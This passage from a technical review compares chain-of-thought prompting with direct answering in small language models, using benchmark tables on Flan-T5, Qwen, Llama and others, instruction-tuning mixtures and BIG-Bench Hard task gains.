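On general questions, reasoning began to help between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters when the training data was general, and between 3 and 7 billion when it was mathematical. On maths questions, reasoning slightly helped even the smallest model when the training data was general. The size at which reasoning starts to help therefore depends on both the training data and the questions, and it is below 7 billion parameters in every row.

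These differences are between two separately trained models rather than two prompts, so they are not strictly CoT gains. The teacher may also have written some reasoning steps with its reasoning mode off, which would make the differences smaller. But the experiment varies size while keeping the teacher, the training questions and the students' pretraining fixed, unlike the comparison between Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM.

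The smaller student models often followed dead ends or merely restated the problem. At every size, reasoning that led to a wrong answer was 1.5 to 2 times as long as reasoning that led to a right one. Boizard and colleagues also found that a larger model without reasoning was often the better use of computation. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers was about as accurate as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning, and took a fifth of the computation to train.

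Qwen3 models can answer with their reasoning mode on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both settings on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 percent with the mode off and 90.9 percent with it on, a gain of 5.2 points. The 235-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points, from 89.2 to 92.7 percent, probably less because it had fewer errors left to correct. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B often reasons even with the mode off, so a comparison with true direct answers might show larger gains.

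### Corrected errors and lost answers

An average gain is the net result of the wrong answers that CoT corrects and the right ones that it spoils. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, counted both on MMLU for 15 models. They call the spoiling of right answers overthinking, whatever the length of the reasoning. If *a* is direct accuracy, *c* the share of wrong direct answers that CoT corrects, and *o* the share of right ones that it spoils, then

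**CoT gain = c × (1 − a) − o × a**

For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, *a* was 53.9 percent, *c* 29.9 percent and *o* 32.8 percent. CoT changed 13.8 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 17.7 percent from right to wrong, a net loss of 3.9 points. The table shows three series of models.

| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
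|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | −3.9 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 60.9 | 63.0 | +2.1 | 35.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | +4.0 | 36.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 75.2 | 78.7 | +3.6 | 36.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | +1.5 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | +0.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3B | 52.4 | 55.9 | +3.5 | 35.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | +5.4 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
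| Llama 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 53.5 | 50.9 | −2.6 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 9B | 69.3 | 69.5 | +0.3 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 72.5 | 73.5 | +1.0 | 34.2 | 11.6 |

The share of answers that chain-of-thought prompting changes from wrong to right varies only moderately with model size. The share it changes from right to wrong falls from 52.6 percent in the smallest Llama to 7.2 percent in the largest. Yang and colleagues conclude that small models lose accuracy mainly because they replace correct answers with wrong ones. Shorter reasoning does not explain the difference, since the small models wrote about as many tokens as the large ones.

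Some of this overthinking may be guesswork. If a model answered each question twice, independently, with a 35 percent chance of being right each time, its second answer would be wrong on 65 percent of the questions it first got right, and right on 35 percent of those it first got wrong. The smallest Llama's rates, 52.6 and 29.4 percent, are not far from these. Where it lost a correct answer, it may have first guessed right by luck rather than been misled by its reasoning.

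The formula also explains why the gain on MMLU falls again in the largest Qwen and Llama models. CoT breaks even when direct accuracy equals c / (c + o). For Llama 8B, that point is about 70 percent, roughly 10 points above its direct accuracy of 60.3 percent. Llama 70B spoils a smaller share of its right answers with CoT, and its break-even point is higher, at about 84 percent. But its direct accuracy is also much higher, only 3 points below break-even, which leaves less room for a gain.

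No one has published these two rates for Flan-T5, but the formula limits what they could be. If the 11-billion model corrected wrong answers at the same rate as Qwen 1.5B, its loss of 4.7 points on MMLU would mean that CoT turned about 36 percent of its right answers into wrong ones. That rate would be close to the rate for Qwen 1.5B, a modern model with about a seventh as many parameters.

### Equal sizes with different training

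Among models trained the same way, larger ones tend to benefit more from CoT, at least until they answer most questions correctly without it. Ariel and colleagues found that the gain on BIG-Bench Hard grew with model size in six or eight of their eight model series, depending on the baseline. Across models trained in different ways, parameter count does not reliably predict whether CoT helps or hurts. On BIG-Bench Hard, CoT lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM by 5.3 points but raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by about 21.

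Yang and colleagues tested Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B, a Qwen model of the same size that differs mainly in being trained specifically to reason. QwQ's direct accuracy on MMLU was slightly lower, at 77.7 percent, but it gained 7.9 points from CoT, compared with 1.5 for Qwen 32B. It corrected 54.6 percent of its wrong answers, a higher share than any other model in the study, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

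Training also affects how well a model of a given size answers without reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 600 million parameters, scored 52.8 percent on MMLU, about the same as the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 when it answered directly. Gemma 3 1B, a larger base model from the same year, scored 26.3 percent, barely above chance. The developers of Qwen3 then trained their small models to reason by using the output of larger ones. They first trained each small model on a larger model's replies, written with and without reasoning, and then adjusted the small model's token probabilities to match the larger model's. This took a tenth of the computing time of the full training used for the largest models.

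Tuning on the Flan mixture had the opposite effect on PaLM with 62 billion parameters. CoT raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by 5.6 points before tuning and lowered it by 2.6 points after tuning.

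## What instruction tuning teaches a model to write

Tuning the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on the Flan mixture raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by 10.1 points with direct answering but by only 1.9 points with CoT. As a result, CoT scored higher than direct answering before tuning but lower afterwards. About 99 percent of the examples in the mixture ask for an answer without reasoning, so a model mostly practises answering directly. When researchers tuned T5 on rationales from many more tasks, it became more accurate with CoT than with direct answers.

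### The contents of the Flan mixture

The mixture combines four sources. The task counts in the table come from Zhou and colleagues, and the shares of training examples come from Longpre and colleagues. The share for the datasets with rationales, about 1 percent, is the remainder after subtracting the shares Longpre and colleagues give for the three large sources.

| Source | Tasks | Share of examples (%) |
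|---|---|---|
| Collection used for the first FLAN model, plus dialogue and programming tasks | 80 | 46 |
| Further tasks from the collection used for T0 | 193 | 28 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, the collection used for Tk-Instruct | 1,554 | 25 |
| Datasets with rationales | 9 | about 1 |

Kim and colleagues count about 180,000 examples in the nine datasets with rationales, or 1.2 percent of the roughly 15 million in the mixture. They blame this imbalance for the smaller Flan models' poor CoT scores.

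The nine datasets also cover a narrow range of reasoning. GSM8K and AQuA contain maths problems, and e-SNLI contains explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. The other six (QASC, QED, StrategyQA, SenseMaking, CREAK and ECQA) mostly involve facts or common sense. None of the nine resembles the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard about swapped objects or unclosed brackets.

### What each ingredient contributes

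Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 several times, leaving out one ingredient of the mixture each time. The ingredients included inverted tasks, in which the model receives the answer and writes the question, and balancing, which adjusts how often each source appears. They also tuned the model on three older collections that had no CoT training prompts. The table gives few-shot scores in percent, and the gains are calculated from them.

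| Tuning data | MMLU direct | BBH direct | BBH CoT | BBH CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan mixture | 52.4 | 39.3 | 35.2 | −4.1 |
| Without rationales | 46.9 | 30.0 | 12.0 | −18.0 |
| Without inverted tasks | 41.2 | 24.2 | 13.0 | −11.2 |
| Without balancing | 45.8 | 24.3 | 15.4 | −8.9 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 38.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | −7.5 |
| First FLAN collection only | 34.8 | 28.3 | 26.9 | −1.4 |
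| T0 collection only | 34.1 | 30.8 | 26.1 | −4.7 |
| Super-Natural Instructions only | 31.1 | 15.6 | 12.5 | −3.1 |

Leaving out the rationales, about 1 percent of the data, lowered the model's score by 23.2 points with CoT and 9.3 points with direct answers. Leaving out the inverted tasks, which contain no reasoning, lowered the CoT score almost as much. The model tuned only on the first FLAN collection, which has no rationales, scored 26.9 percent with CoT. It may have answered directly despite the reasoning in the exemplars, which would explain why its CoT and direct scores are so close. A lack of rationales therefore does not always make the CoT score collapse, but the model tuned on the full mixture clearly needed them.

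Without exemplars, CoT raised accuracy in the same experiment instead of lowering it. The model tuned on the full mixture scored 26.2 percent with direct answers and 33.9 percent with CoT, a gain of 7.7 points. In the zero-shot test by Kim and colleagues, a Flan-T5 of this size had almost the same CoT score, but its direct score was about 11 points higher than the first model's, so CoT lowered its accuracy. Kim and colleagues ranked the answer options, whereas the first model's low direct score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Adding exemplars raised that model's direct score by 13.1 points and its CoT score by only 1.3.

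Longpre and colleagues found that making just 5 percent of the training prompts few-shot markedly improved zero-shot accuracy, and that including at least 10 percent zero-shot prompts improved few-shot accuracy. They had expected training on several kinds of prompt to involve a trade-off, particularly in small models. The best proportion of few-shot prompts was anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

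In another experiment, they gave all sources equal weight and removed one at a time. Removing the nine datasets with rationales lowered accuracy on a set of reasoning tests from 41.4 to 29.1 percent but lowered MMLU accuracy by only half a point. The researchers then used the effects on MMLU to guide how they weighted the sources. Compared with equal weights, the new weights raised MMLU accuracy from 47.3 to 48.1 percent but lowered accuracy on the reasoning tests from 41.4 to 40.1 percent.

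### Scores before and after tuning

Zhou and colleagues also list scores for the models before tuning. The table gives few-shot accuracies on BIG-Bench Hard in percent, with gains in points.

| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | CoT, before | CoT, after | Gain, before | Gain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | 27.4 | 40.2 | 19.3 | 35.9 | −8.1 | −4.3 |
| T5, 11 billion | 29.5 | 45.6 | 19.3 | 41.6 | −10.2 | −4.0 |
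| PaLM, 8 billion | 30.8 | 36.4 | 30.1 | 31.1 | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 37.4 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 | +5.6 | −2.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 49.1 | 57.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 | +14.6 | +8.4 |

At every size of PaLM, tuning raised the direct score by 5.6 to 10.1 points but the CoT score by at most 2.6. PaLM could already continue the pattern of a few-shot CoT prompt before tuning, and the small number of rationales in the tuning mixture added little to that ability.

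T5 started much lower. Before tuning, its direct score was below 30 percent at every size, and its CoT score was lower still. On MMLU, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 19.1 percent with CoT, which is below chance, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that could be scored. Its pretraining had included few examples of a chain of thought followed by an answer. Tuning raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by 22.3 points with CoT and 16.1 points with direct answering. This narrowed the gap by which CoT trailed direct answering, probably in part because the model learned the expected format.

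The untuned mixture-of-experts models had an even clearer problem with format. The base model of Flan-Switch scored 0.0 percent on BIG-Bench Hard with direct answers, and 47.9 percent after tuning.

The mixture does not always favour direct answering. On MMLU, tuning the 62-billion-parameter PaLM raised its CoT score by 7.9 points and its direct score by 4.5, so CoT's deficit relative to direct answering shrank from 6.1 points to 2.7. At 540 billion parameters, the deficit shrank from 8.4 points to 2.6. CoT may have gained more because several of the nine rationale datasets contain short explanations of factual questions, which are closer to MMLU than to the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. The 8-billion PaLM's results are little evidence either way, because before tuning it scored near chance on MMLU with both methods.

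### Testing the encoder-decoder design

Flan-T5's encoder-decoder design could also be why CoT lowers its scores, since most models that benefit from CoT are decoder-only. But decoder-only models can also lose accuracy with CoT after Flan tuning. CoT lowered the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, which is decoder-only, on both benchmarks, and by more than it lowered those of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The two models have the same tuning data and use nearly the same amount of computation per token.

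Flan-T5 was also more accurate than Flan-PaLM when both used CoT. It scored 46.3 percent, against 36.9 percent for Flan-PaLM, on three datasets of maths word problems and one of general-knowledge questions. Some of these datasets supplied rationales for the tuning, so the scores partly measure how well each model learned from those rationales.

Flan-T5's architecture may still contribute to its loss of accuracy, since this comparison doesn't isolate architecture. The two models had different pretraining data and objectives, and Flan-T5 has 3 billion more parameters. They could also lose accuracy for different reasons. Testing this would require varying only the architecture and measuring both scores.

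*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It pretrained models of both designs on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and then tuned them on FLAN data. After tuning, the encoder-decoder models matched or beat the decoder-only ones on a range of tasks. However, the two designs had different pretraining objectives, and the comparison measured overall accuracy, not the gain from CoT.

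Newer encoder-decoder models can also score well when they reason in writing. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) converted Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 models by copying their parameters into an encoder and a decoder and continuing the pretraining. The resulting T5Gemma models have about twice the parameters but need similar computation to answer. The table compares them before instruction tuning, with accuracies in percent.

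| Test | Gemma 2, 2 billion | T5Gemma, 2 + 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | T5Gemma, 9 + 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, three CoT exemplars | 40.2 | 51.9 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K, five exemplars | 23.7 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| MMLU, five exemplars | 51.9 | 46.8 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

The smaller T5Gemma did much better than the original model on BIG-Bench Hard with CoT but worse on MMLU. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the encoder-decoder design specifically hindered written reasoning. Extra training explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers trained the original 2-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens, its average across all their tests closed a little over a third of the gap to T5Gemma. They did not report direct-answering scores on BIG-Bench Hard, so we cannot calculate the gain from CoT.

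In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) lightly tuned encoder-decoder models on the output of a stronger model. The version with about 1 billion parameters each in its encoder and decoder rose from 28.5 percent on BIG-Bench Hard before tuning to 59.2 percent after it, although the prompts may have differed between the two tests. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, roughly five times as large, scored 41.6 percent with CoT. T5Gemma 2 had newer pretraining as well as newer tuning data, so the tuning data alone cannot account for the difference between the two models.

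### The CoT Collection

To correct the imbalance in the Flan mixture, Kim and colleagues built the CoT Collection, which has 1.84 million rationales for 1,060 of the mixture's tasks. They sorted the tasks into 26 groups, wrote six to eight example rationales for each group, and generated the rest by prompting Codex with these examples.

Codex saw the correct answer before writing each rationale. The researchers found this order crucial for good rationales, probably because Codex only had to explain the answer, not find it. They discarded rationales that did not contain the answer, repeated themselves or were too long. They also left out tasks such as sentiment analysis and working out what a pronoun refers to, because Codex's rationales for them were short and uninformative.

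A rationale can pass these filters and still be wrong. One task in the collection is to remove every repeated number from the list 3, 5, 1, 0, 3. The rationale includes a step to keep one of the 3s but ends with the correct answer, 5, 1, 0, which contains no 3. Training on this example trains a model to write a step that contradicts its answer.

Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5 further on the collection and called the result CoT-T5. They also trained the original T5 on the collection alone. The table gives zero-shot averages over the 27 BIG-Bench Hard datasets.

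| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 37.14 | 34.06 | −3.08 |
| T5 with the CoT Collection only, 3 billion | 35.52 | 37.95 | +2.43 |
| CoT-T5, 3 billion | 36.18 | 38.40 | +2.22 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 40.99 | 38.57 | −2.42 |
| T5 with the CoT Collection only, 11 billion | 38.76 | 40.02 | +1.26 |
| CoT-T5, 11 billion | 42.56 | 42.20 | −0.36 |

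T5 trained only on the CoT Collection was more accurate with CoT than with direct answering at both sizes. This is the strongest evidence that neither T5's size nor its encoder-decoder design necessarily makes CoT less accurate than direct answering. Its direct answers were less accurate than Flan-T5's, which explains part of the change, but its CoT scores were also higher, by 3.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.5 at 11 billion. Training and testing both used the phrase "Let's think step by step", so familiarity with the format may also have contributed.

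The improvements in the paper's summary are calculated differently for the two model sizes. The 4.34-point improvement for the 3-billion-parameter model is the rise in its CoT score. The 2.60-point improvement for the 11-billion-parameter model matches the rise in the average of its direct and CoT scores, from 39.78 to 42.38. Its CoT score alone rose by 3.63 points. The smaller model's average rose by only 1.69 points because its direct score fell slightly.

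The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Flan-T5 scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard with CoT when trained on 10,000 examples spread over all 1,060 tasks than when trained on all 180,000 examples from the nine older datasets.

Training on rationales can also improve direct answers. Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter T0 on rationales for 163 tasks and tested it on 11 other language datasets. Its direct score rose from 51.4 to 59.7 percent, almost as high as the 60.1 percent the trained model scored with CoT.

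Flan-T5 did worse when its few training examples for a new task included rationales. With 64 examples from each of four legal and medical datasets, the 11-billion-parameter model averaged 66.6 percent after training on answers alone and 65.2 percent after training on rationales and answers. CoT-T5 reached 69.0 percent with the same rationales, so it seems to have benefited from its earlier training on rationales.

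### Specialising in mathematics

Training on rationales from a single kind of task can destroy accuracy on others. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-T5 on maths solutions written by a version of Codex. Codex wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K questions, and the researchers kept the about 130,000 solutions that had the correct answer. The table gives accuracies in percent before and after this training.

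| Flan-T5 size | GSM8K with CoT | BBH direct | BBH CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The models also improved on most of the other maths datasets, although the 11-billion-parameter model fell from 39.7 to 35.6 percent on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the results to limited capacity. They argue that a small model has to give up general abilities to become good at one thing, while a large model can be good at many.

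A score of 0.0 percent is far below chance, which suggests another cause. The specialised models had probably stopped writing answers in the required form, and may have ended their replies with a number, as GSM8K solutions do. The CoT score had already dropped to zero at the first check during training, while maths accuracy was still rising gradually.

CoT-T5 is also evidence against a strict capacity limit. It has the same sizes and architecture as Flan-T5, but its CoT scores on BIG-Bench Hard are higher because it was trained on rationales for many kinds of task. Narrow training data therefore probably caused much of the collapse.

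Fu and colleagues also found that a model trained on prompts with exemplars could still answer without them, but one trained only on zero-shot prompts gradually lost its ability to use exemplars. Flan-T5 was a better starting point for specialisation than the original T5. At 3 billion parameters, Flan-T5 reached 23.8 percent on the GSM8K validation questions and T5 reached 20.6 percent, even though T5 had started below 1 percent.

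### Longer reasoning in newer small models

By 2025, researchers were training small models on much longer chains of thought, in which a stronger model checks its work and tries several approaches. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether small models benefit from this. They trained ten instruction-tuned models on the same 7,500 maths problems, with either long solutions from one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model or short solutions from another. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

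| Model | Long solutions (%) | Short solutions (%) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | Short |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | Short |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | Short |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | Long |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | Long |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | Long |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | Short |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | Short |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | Long |
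| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | Long |

Models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and all the larger ones did better with long solutions. The smallest differences mean little because one of the five benchmarks appears to have only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the average by about 0.7 points. Training mostly changed how often the models used words such as "wait" and "but", so a small model may pick up the style of long reasoning without being able to carry it out.

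Li and colleagues also found that training on a mix of long and short solutions worked better than training on either kind alone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 percent when trained on one long solution for every four short ones. A small model already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size.

Other results on long reasoning data are mixed. In its review of earlier work, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reports that even a small amount of such data can sharply lower the accuracy of small models. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) describes training two models on the same set of long solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model lost earlier abilities, while the 11-billion-parameter model improved by 12.3 percent on a Polish reasoning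 test and 15.0 percent on an English one. The two models differ in more than size.

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that developers' own reasoning versions of their models usually scored higher than the instruction-tuned versions. But the reasoning versions of the Ministral models did worse on almost every dataset.

Where reasoning training helps, part of the benefit comes from recovering after mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones at sizes from 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to label the behaviours and faults in each reply. The reasoning models corrected themselves in about 21 to 55 percent of replies, compared with 3 to 15 percent for the instruction-tuned models.

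When their replies contained at least one reasoning error, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8 percent of the time on MATH-500, compared with 17.8 percent for the instruction-tuned models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figures were 16.8 and 6.3 percent. A model that has learned to recover from wrong steps therefore needs less accuracy per step for CoT to match direct answering. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often, at 24.5 percent compared with 11.1 percent. GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it labelled the replies, which may have influenced how it judged the reasoning.

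The reasoning models also expressed doubt much more often, but replies that expressed doubt were less often correct. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that a model may hedge because it is confused, so hedging does not necessarily cause the errors.

Training on direct answers can still make a newer model better at answering without reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can predict which research ideas will succeed. After training on direct answers, Qwen3 scored 63.4 percent on one set of questions. Four kinds of reasoning training gave scores between 56.5 and 67.5 percent, so reasoning was only sometimes better.

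Further tuning can also remove reasoning that a model has already learned. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 2,674 chemistry examples could improve their chemistry answers while making them less likely to write valid reasoning. Three other training methods, including distillation, improved the chemistry scores and preserved the reasoning.

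## BIG-Bench Hard: which tasks gain and which lose

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three research conferences in 2024 and found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting with direct answering, in 110 of the papers. On average, CoT raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose by 0.7 points, from 56.1 without CoT to 56.8 with it.

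Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or formal logic. They classed BIG-Bench Hard as a mixed dataset, and it gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than any other dataset outside the three groups. Many of its tasks are symbolic problems presented in another form. Navigate requires counting steps, though it looks like a spatial puzzle, and temporal sequences requires deduction.

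These averages cover only the models and tasks for which other researchers published results, and they may have been more likely to publish comparisons in which CoT helped. A small model's scores on each task would show whether the same division holds for it.

### Three small models on the same tasks

The Flan-T5 scores below come from Kim and colleagues, and the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scores come from Mehrafarin and Konstas. All three models were tested without exemplars. Kim and colleagues required the model to write a rationale and then ranked the answer options, while Mehrafarin and Konstas varied only the general instruction before the question, asking for either step-by-step reasoning or the answer alone. Their models could write up to 1,024 tokens, and a program searched each reply for the final answer, counting unreadable replies as wrong.

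Parse failures could therefore lower the scores of Llama and Qwen on these tasks, but not those of Flan-T5. The gains within a column are more reliable than small differences between columns.

Each cell gives the direct score, the CoT score and the gain in points. Chance is 100 percent divided by the number of options. Some gains for Llama and Qwen differ by a point from the difference between the scores shown because the researchers calculated the gains before rounding the scores.

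| Task | Chance (%) | Flan-T5 11B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled objects (3) | 33.3 | 24.4 → 28.8 (+4.4) | 33 → 63 (+30) | 27 → 82 (+54) |
| Shuffled objects (5) | 20.0 | 15.2 → 19.6 (+4.4) | 16 → 58 (+42) | 19 → 84 (+64) |
| Shuffled objects (7) | 14.3 | 12.0 → 13.2 (+1.2) | 16 → 45 (+29) | 13 → 74 (+61) |
| Web of lies | 50.0 | 50.0 → 52.8 (+2.8) | 51 → 92 (+40) | 58 → 95 (+37) |
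| Boolean expressions | 50.0 | 56.8 → 51.6 (−5.2) | 58 → 84 (+26) | 72 → 95 (+23) |
| Logical deduction (3) | 33.3 | 74.4 → 66.4 (−8.0) | 51 → 74 (+23) | 76 → 88 (+12) |
| Logical deduction (7) | 14.3 | 60.0 → 57.6 (−2.4) | 30 → 42 (+12) | 50 → 52 (+2) |
| Hyperbaton | 50.0 | 70.8 → 55.2 (−15.6) | 74 → 78 (+4) | 60 → 83 (+22) |
| Snarks | 50.0 | 70.2 → 59.5 (−10.7) | 62 → 71 (+9) | 74 → 76 (+3) |
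| Movie recommendation | 25.0 | 36.4 → 32.4 (−4.0) | 63 → 53 (−10) | 66 → 60 (−6) |
| Ruin names | 25.0 | 34.4 → 31.6 (−2.8) | 71 → 62 (−9) | 54 → 51 (−3) |

As in the published comparisons, Llama and Qwen gain most from CoT on shuffled objects and web of lies, where a short procedure gives the answer, and lose on movie recommendation and ruin names. Llama's CoT score fell from 63 percent on questions with three objects to 45 percent on those with seven, while its average response grew from 136 to 307 tokens.

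Flan-T5 scored higher with CoT on four of the 23 datasets with fixed options, the same on one and lower on 18. The four are web of lies and the three versions of shuffled objects, which are also among the tasks where Llama and Qwen gain most. Compared with chance levels, however, Flan-T5's scores on these tasks don't suggest that it has a weak form of the same ability.

### Scores that guessing would match

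Flan-T5 scored 24.4 percent on three shuffled objects with direct answering and 28.8 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, but guessing would score 33.3 percent. Its scores also rose on five and seven objects, but were below chance with both methods. On web of lies, it rose from 50.0 to 52.8 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent. None of these four gains is evidence that it followed the swaps or worked out who was lying.

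A model can score below chance if it tends to choose an option that is usually wrong. Writing text first might weaken that tendency and bring the score closer to 33.3 percent, even if the model does not track the objects. Llama and Qwen also scored near or below chance on shuffled objects when they answered directly, but their CoT scores were far above chance.

The original T5, before instruction tuning, provides a rough check on these levels. Zhou and colleagues report that its direct accuracy on tracking three shuffled objects was between 31.6 and 33.2 percent at all five sizes.

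On tasks with two options, a model can sometimes beat random guessing by always giving the same answer. Several models in those results scored exactly 42.0 percent on navigate, and several others scored exactly 58.0 percent. This would happen if one option were correct for 58 percent of the questions and each model chose the same option every time. In the zero-shot test, Flan-T5 scored 61.6 percent on navigate with direct answers and 60.8 with CoT, only about three points above what a constant answer would score. Scores of 46.0 and 54.0 percent also recur on Boolean expressions, so Flan-T5's scores of 56.8 and 51.6 there show little ability to evaluate the expressions.

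Some questions also contain shortcuts. Kazemi and colleagues found a triangle shortcut in geometric shapes, which a model can use by writing out a count of the line commands, without working out what the code draws. CoT raised Llama's score on this task from 18 to 41 percent and Qwen's from 44 to 61 percent, and some of that improvement may come from counting.

While designing a harder version of the Boolean expressions task, Kazemi and colleagues made the expressions much longer, but their test model still got most of them right. The model evaluated each expression directly as a line of Python code. A high score on such a task may therefore come more from training on code than from general skill in logic.

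### How large a gain has to be

Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks have 250 questions, so a different set of questions of the same kind could give a noticeably different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of questions. At 50 percent accuracy on 250 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 6 points in either direction. The margin is about 7 points for snarks and 8 for penguins in a table, which has 146 questions.

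The standard error for a model that guesses on the three-object version of the shuffled objects task is 3.0 points. Flan-T5's CoT score of 28.8 percent is 1.5 standard errors below chance, which is consistent with guessing. Its direct score is three standard errors below chance, which guessing is unlikely to produce. Llama's CoT score is about ten standard errors above chance.

The uncertainty of a gain is different, because both methods use the same questions. Only answers that change between right and wrong affect the gain. Let b be the share of all questions that CoT changes from wrong to right, and c the share it changes from right to wrong:

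**standard error of the gain = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)**

No figures are available for how many of Flan-T5's answers on BIG-Bench Hard CoT changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. On MMLU, CoT changed about 31 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers in one of these ways. If about 30 percent changed on a task with 250 questions, the standard error of the gain would be 3.5 points, so a gain or loss would have to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance.

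None of Flan-T5's four zero-shot gains is that large, but six of its losses are. Besides hyperbaton, snarks and logical deduction with three objects, these are salient translation error detection (13.6 points), geometric shapes (8.8) and date understanding (8.0). With 23 tasks, about one would exceed the margin by chance. The average is more certain than any single task's result because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. On the same assumption, the margin for the average is about 1.4 points, so Flan-T5's average loss of 3.7 points is well outside it.

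### The same tasks with exemplars

Zhou and colleagues report few-shot scores for 27 tasks, counting each version of a puzzle separately. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with CoT on seven tasks, the same on four and worse on 16.

Only three losses exceed 7 points in both the zero-shot and few-shot tests. In the few-shot test, Flan-T5 lost 18.4 points on hyperbaton, 17.2 on logical deduction with three objects and 16.0 on date understanding. From the zero-shot to the few-shot test, a loss of 10.7 points on snarks became a gain of 1.7, and a loss of 8.8 on geometric shapes became a gain of 10.8. Small gains on three and five shuffled objects became losses of 4.0 and 6.0 points.

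Some losses from CoT grew in the few-shot test because exemplars helped direct answers more than CoT answers. On reasoning about colored objects, the direct score rose from 23.2 percent zero-shot to 58.8 percent few-shot, while the CoT score rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent. The loss therefore grew from 0.4 to 12.0 points.

The table gives the few-shot gains for each size of Flan-T5, in points.

| Task | 80 million | 250 million | 780 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
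|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled objects (3) | −5.2 | −1.2 | −2.0 | +0.4 | −4.0 |
| Web of lies | −16.8 | −5.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Boolean expressions | −14.4 | −2.0 | −6.0 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Logical deduction (3) | −0.8 | −2.0 | −16.4 | −15.2 | −17.2 |
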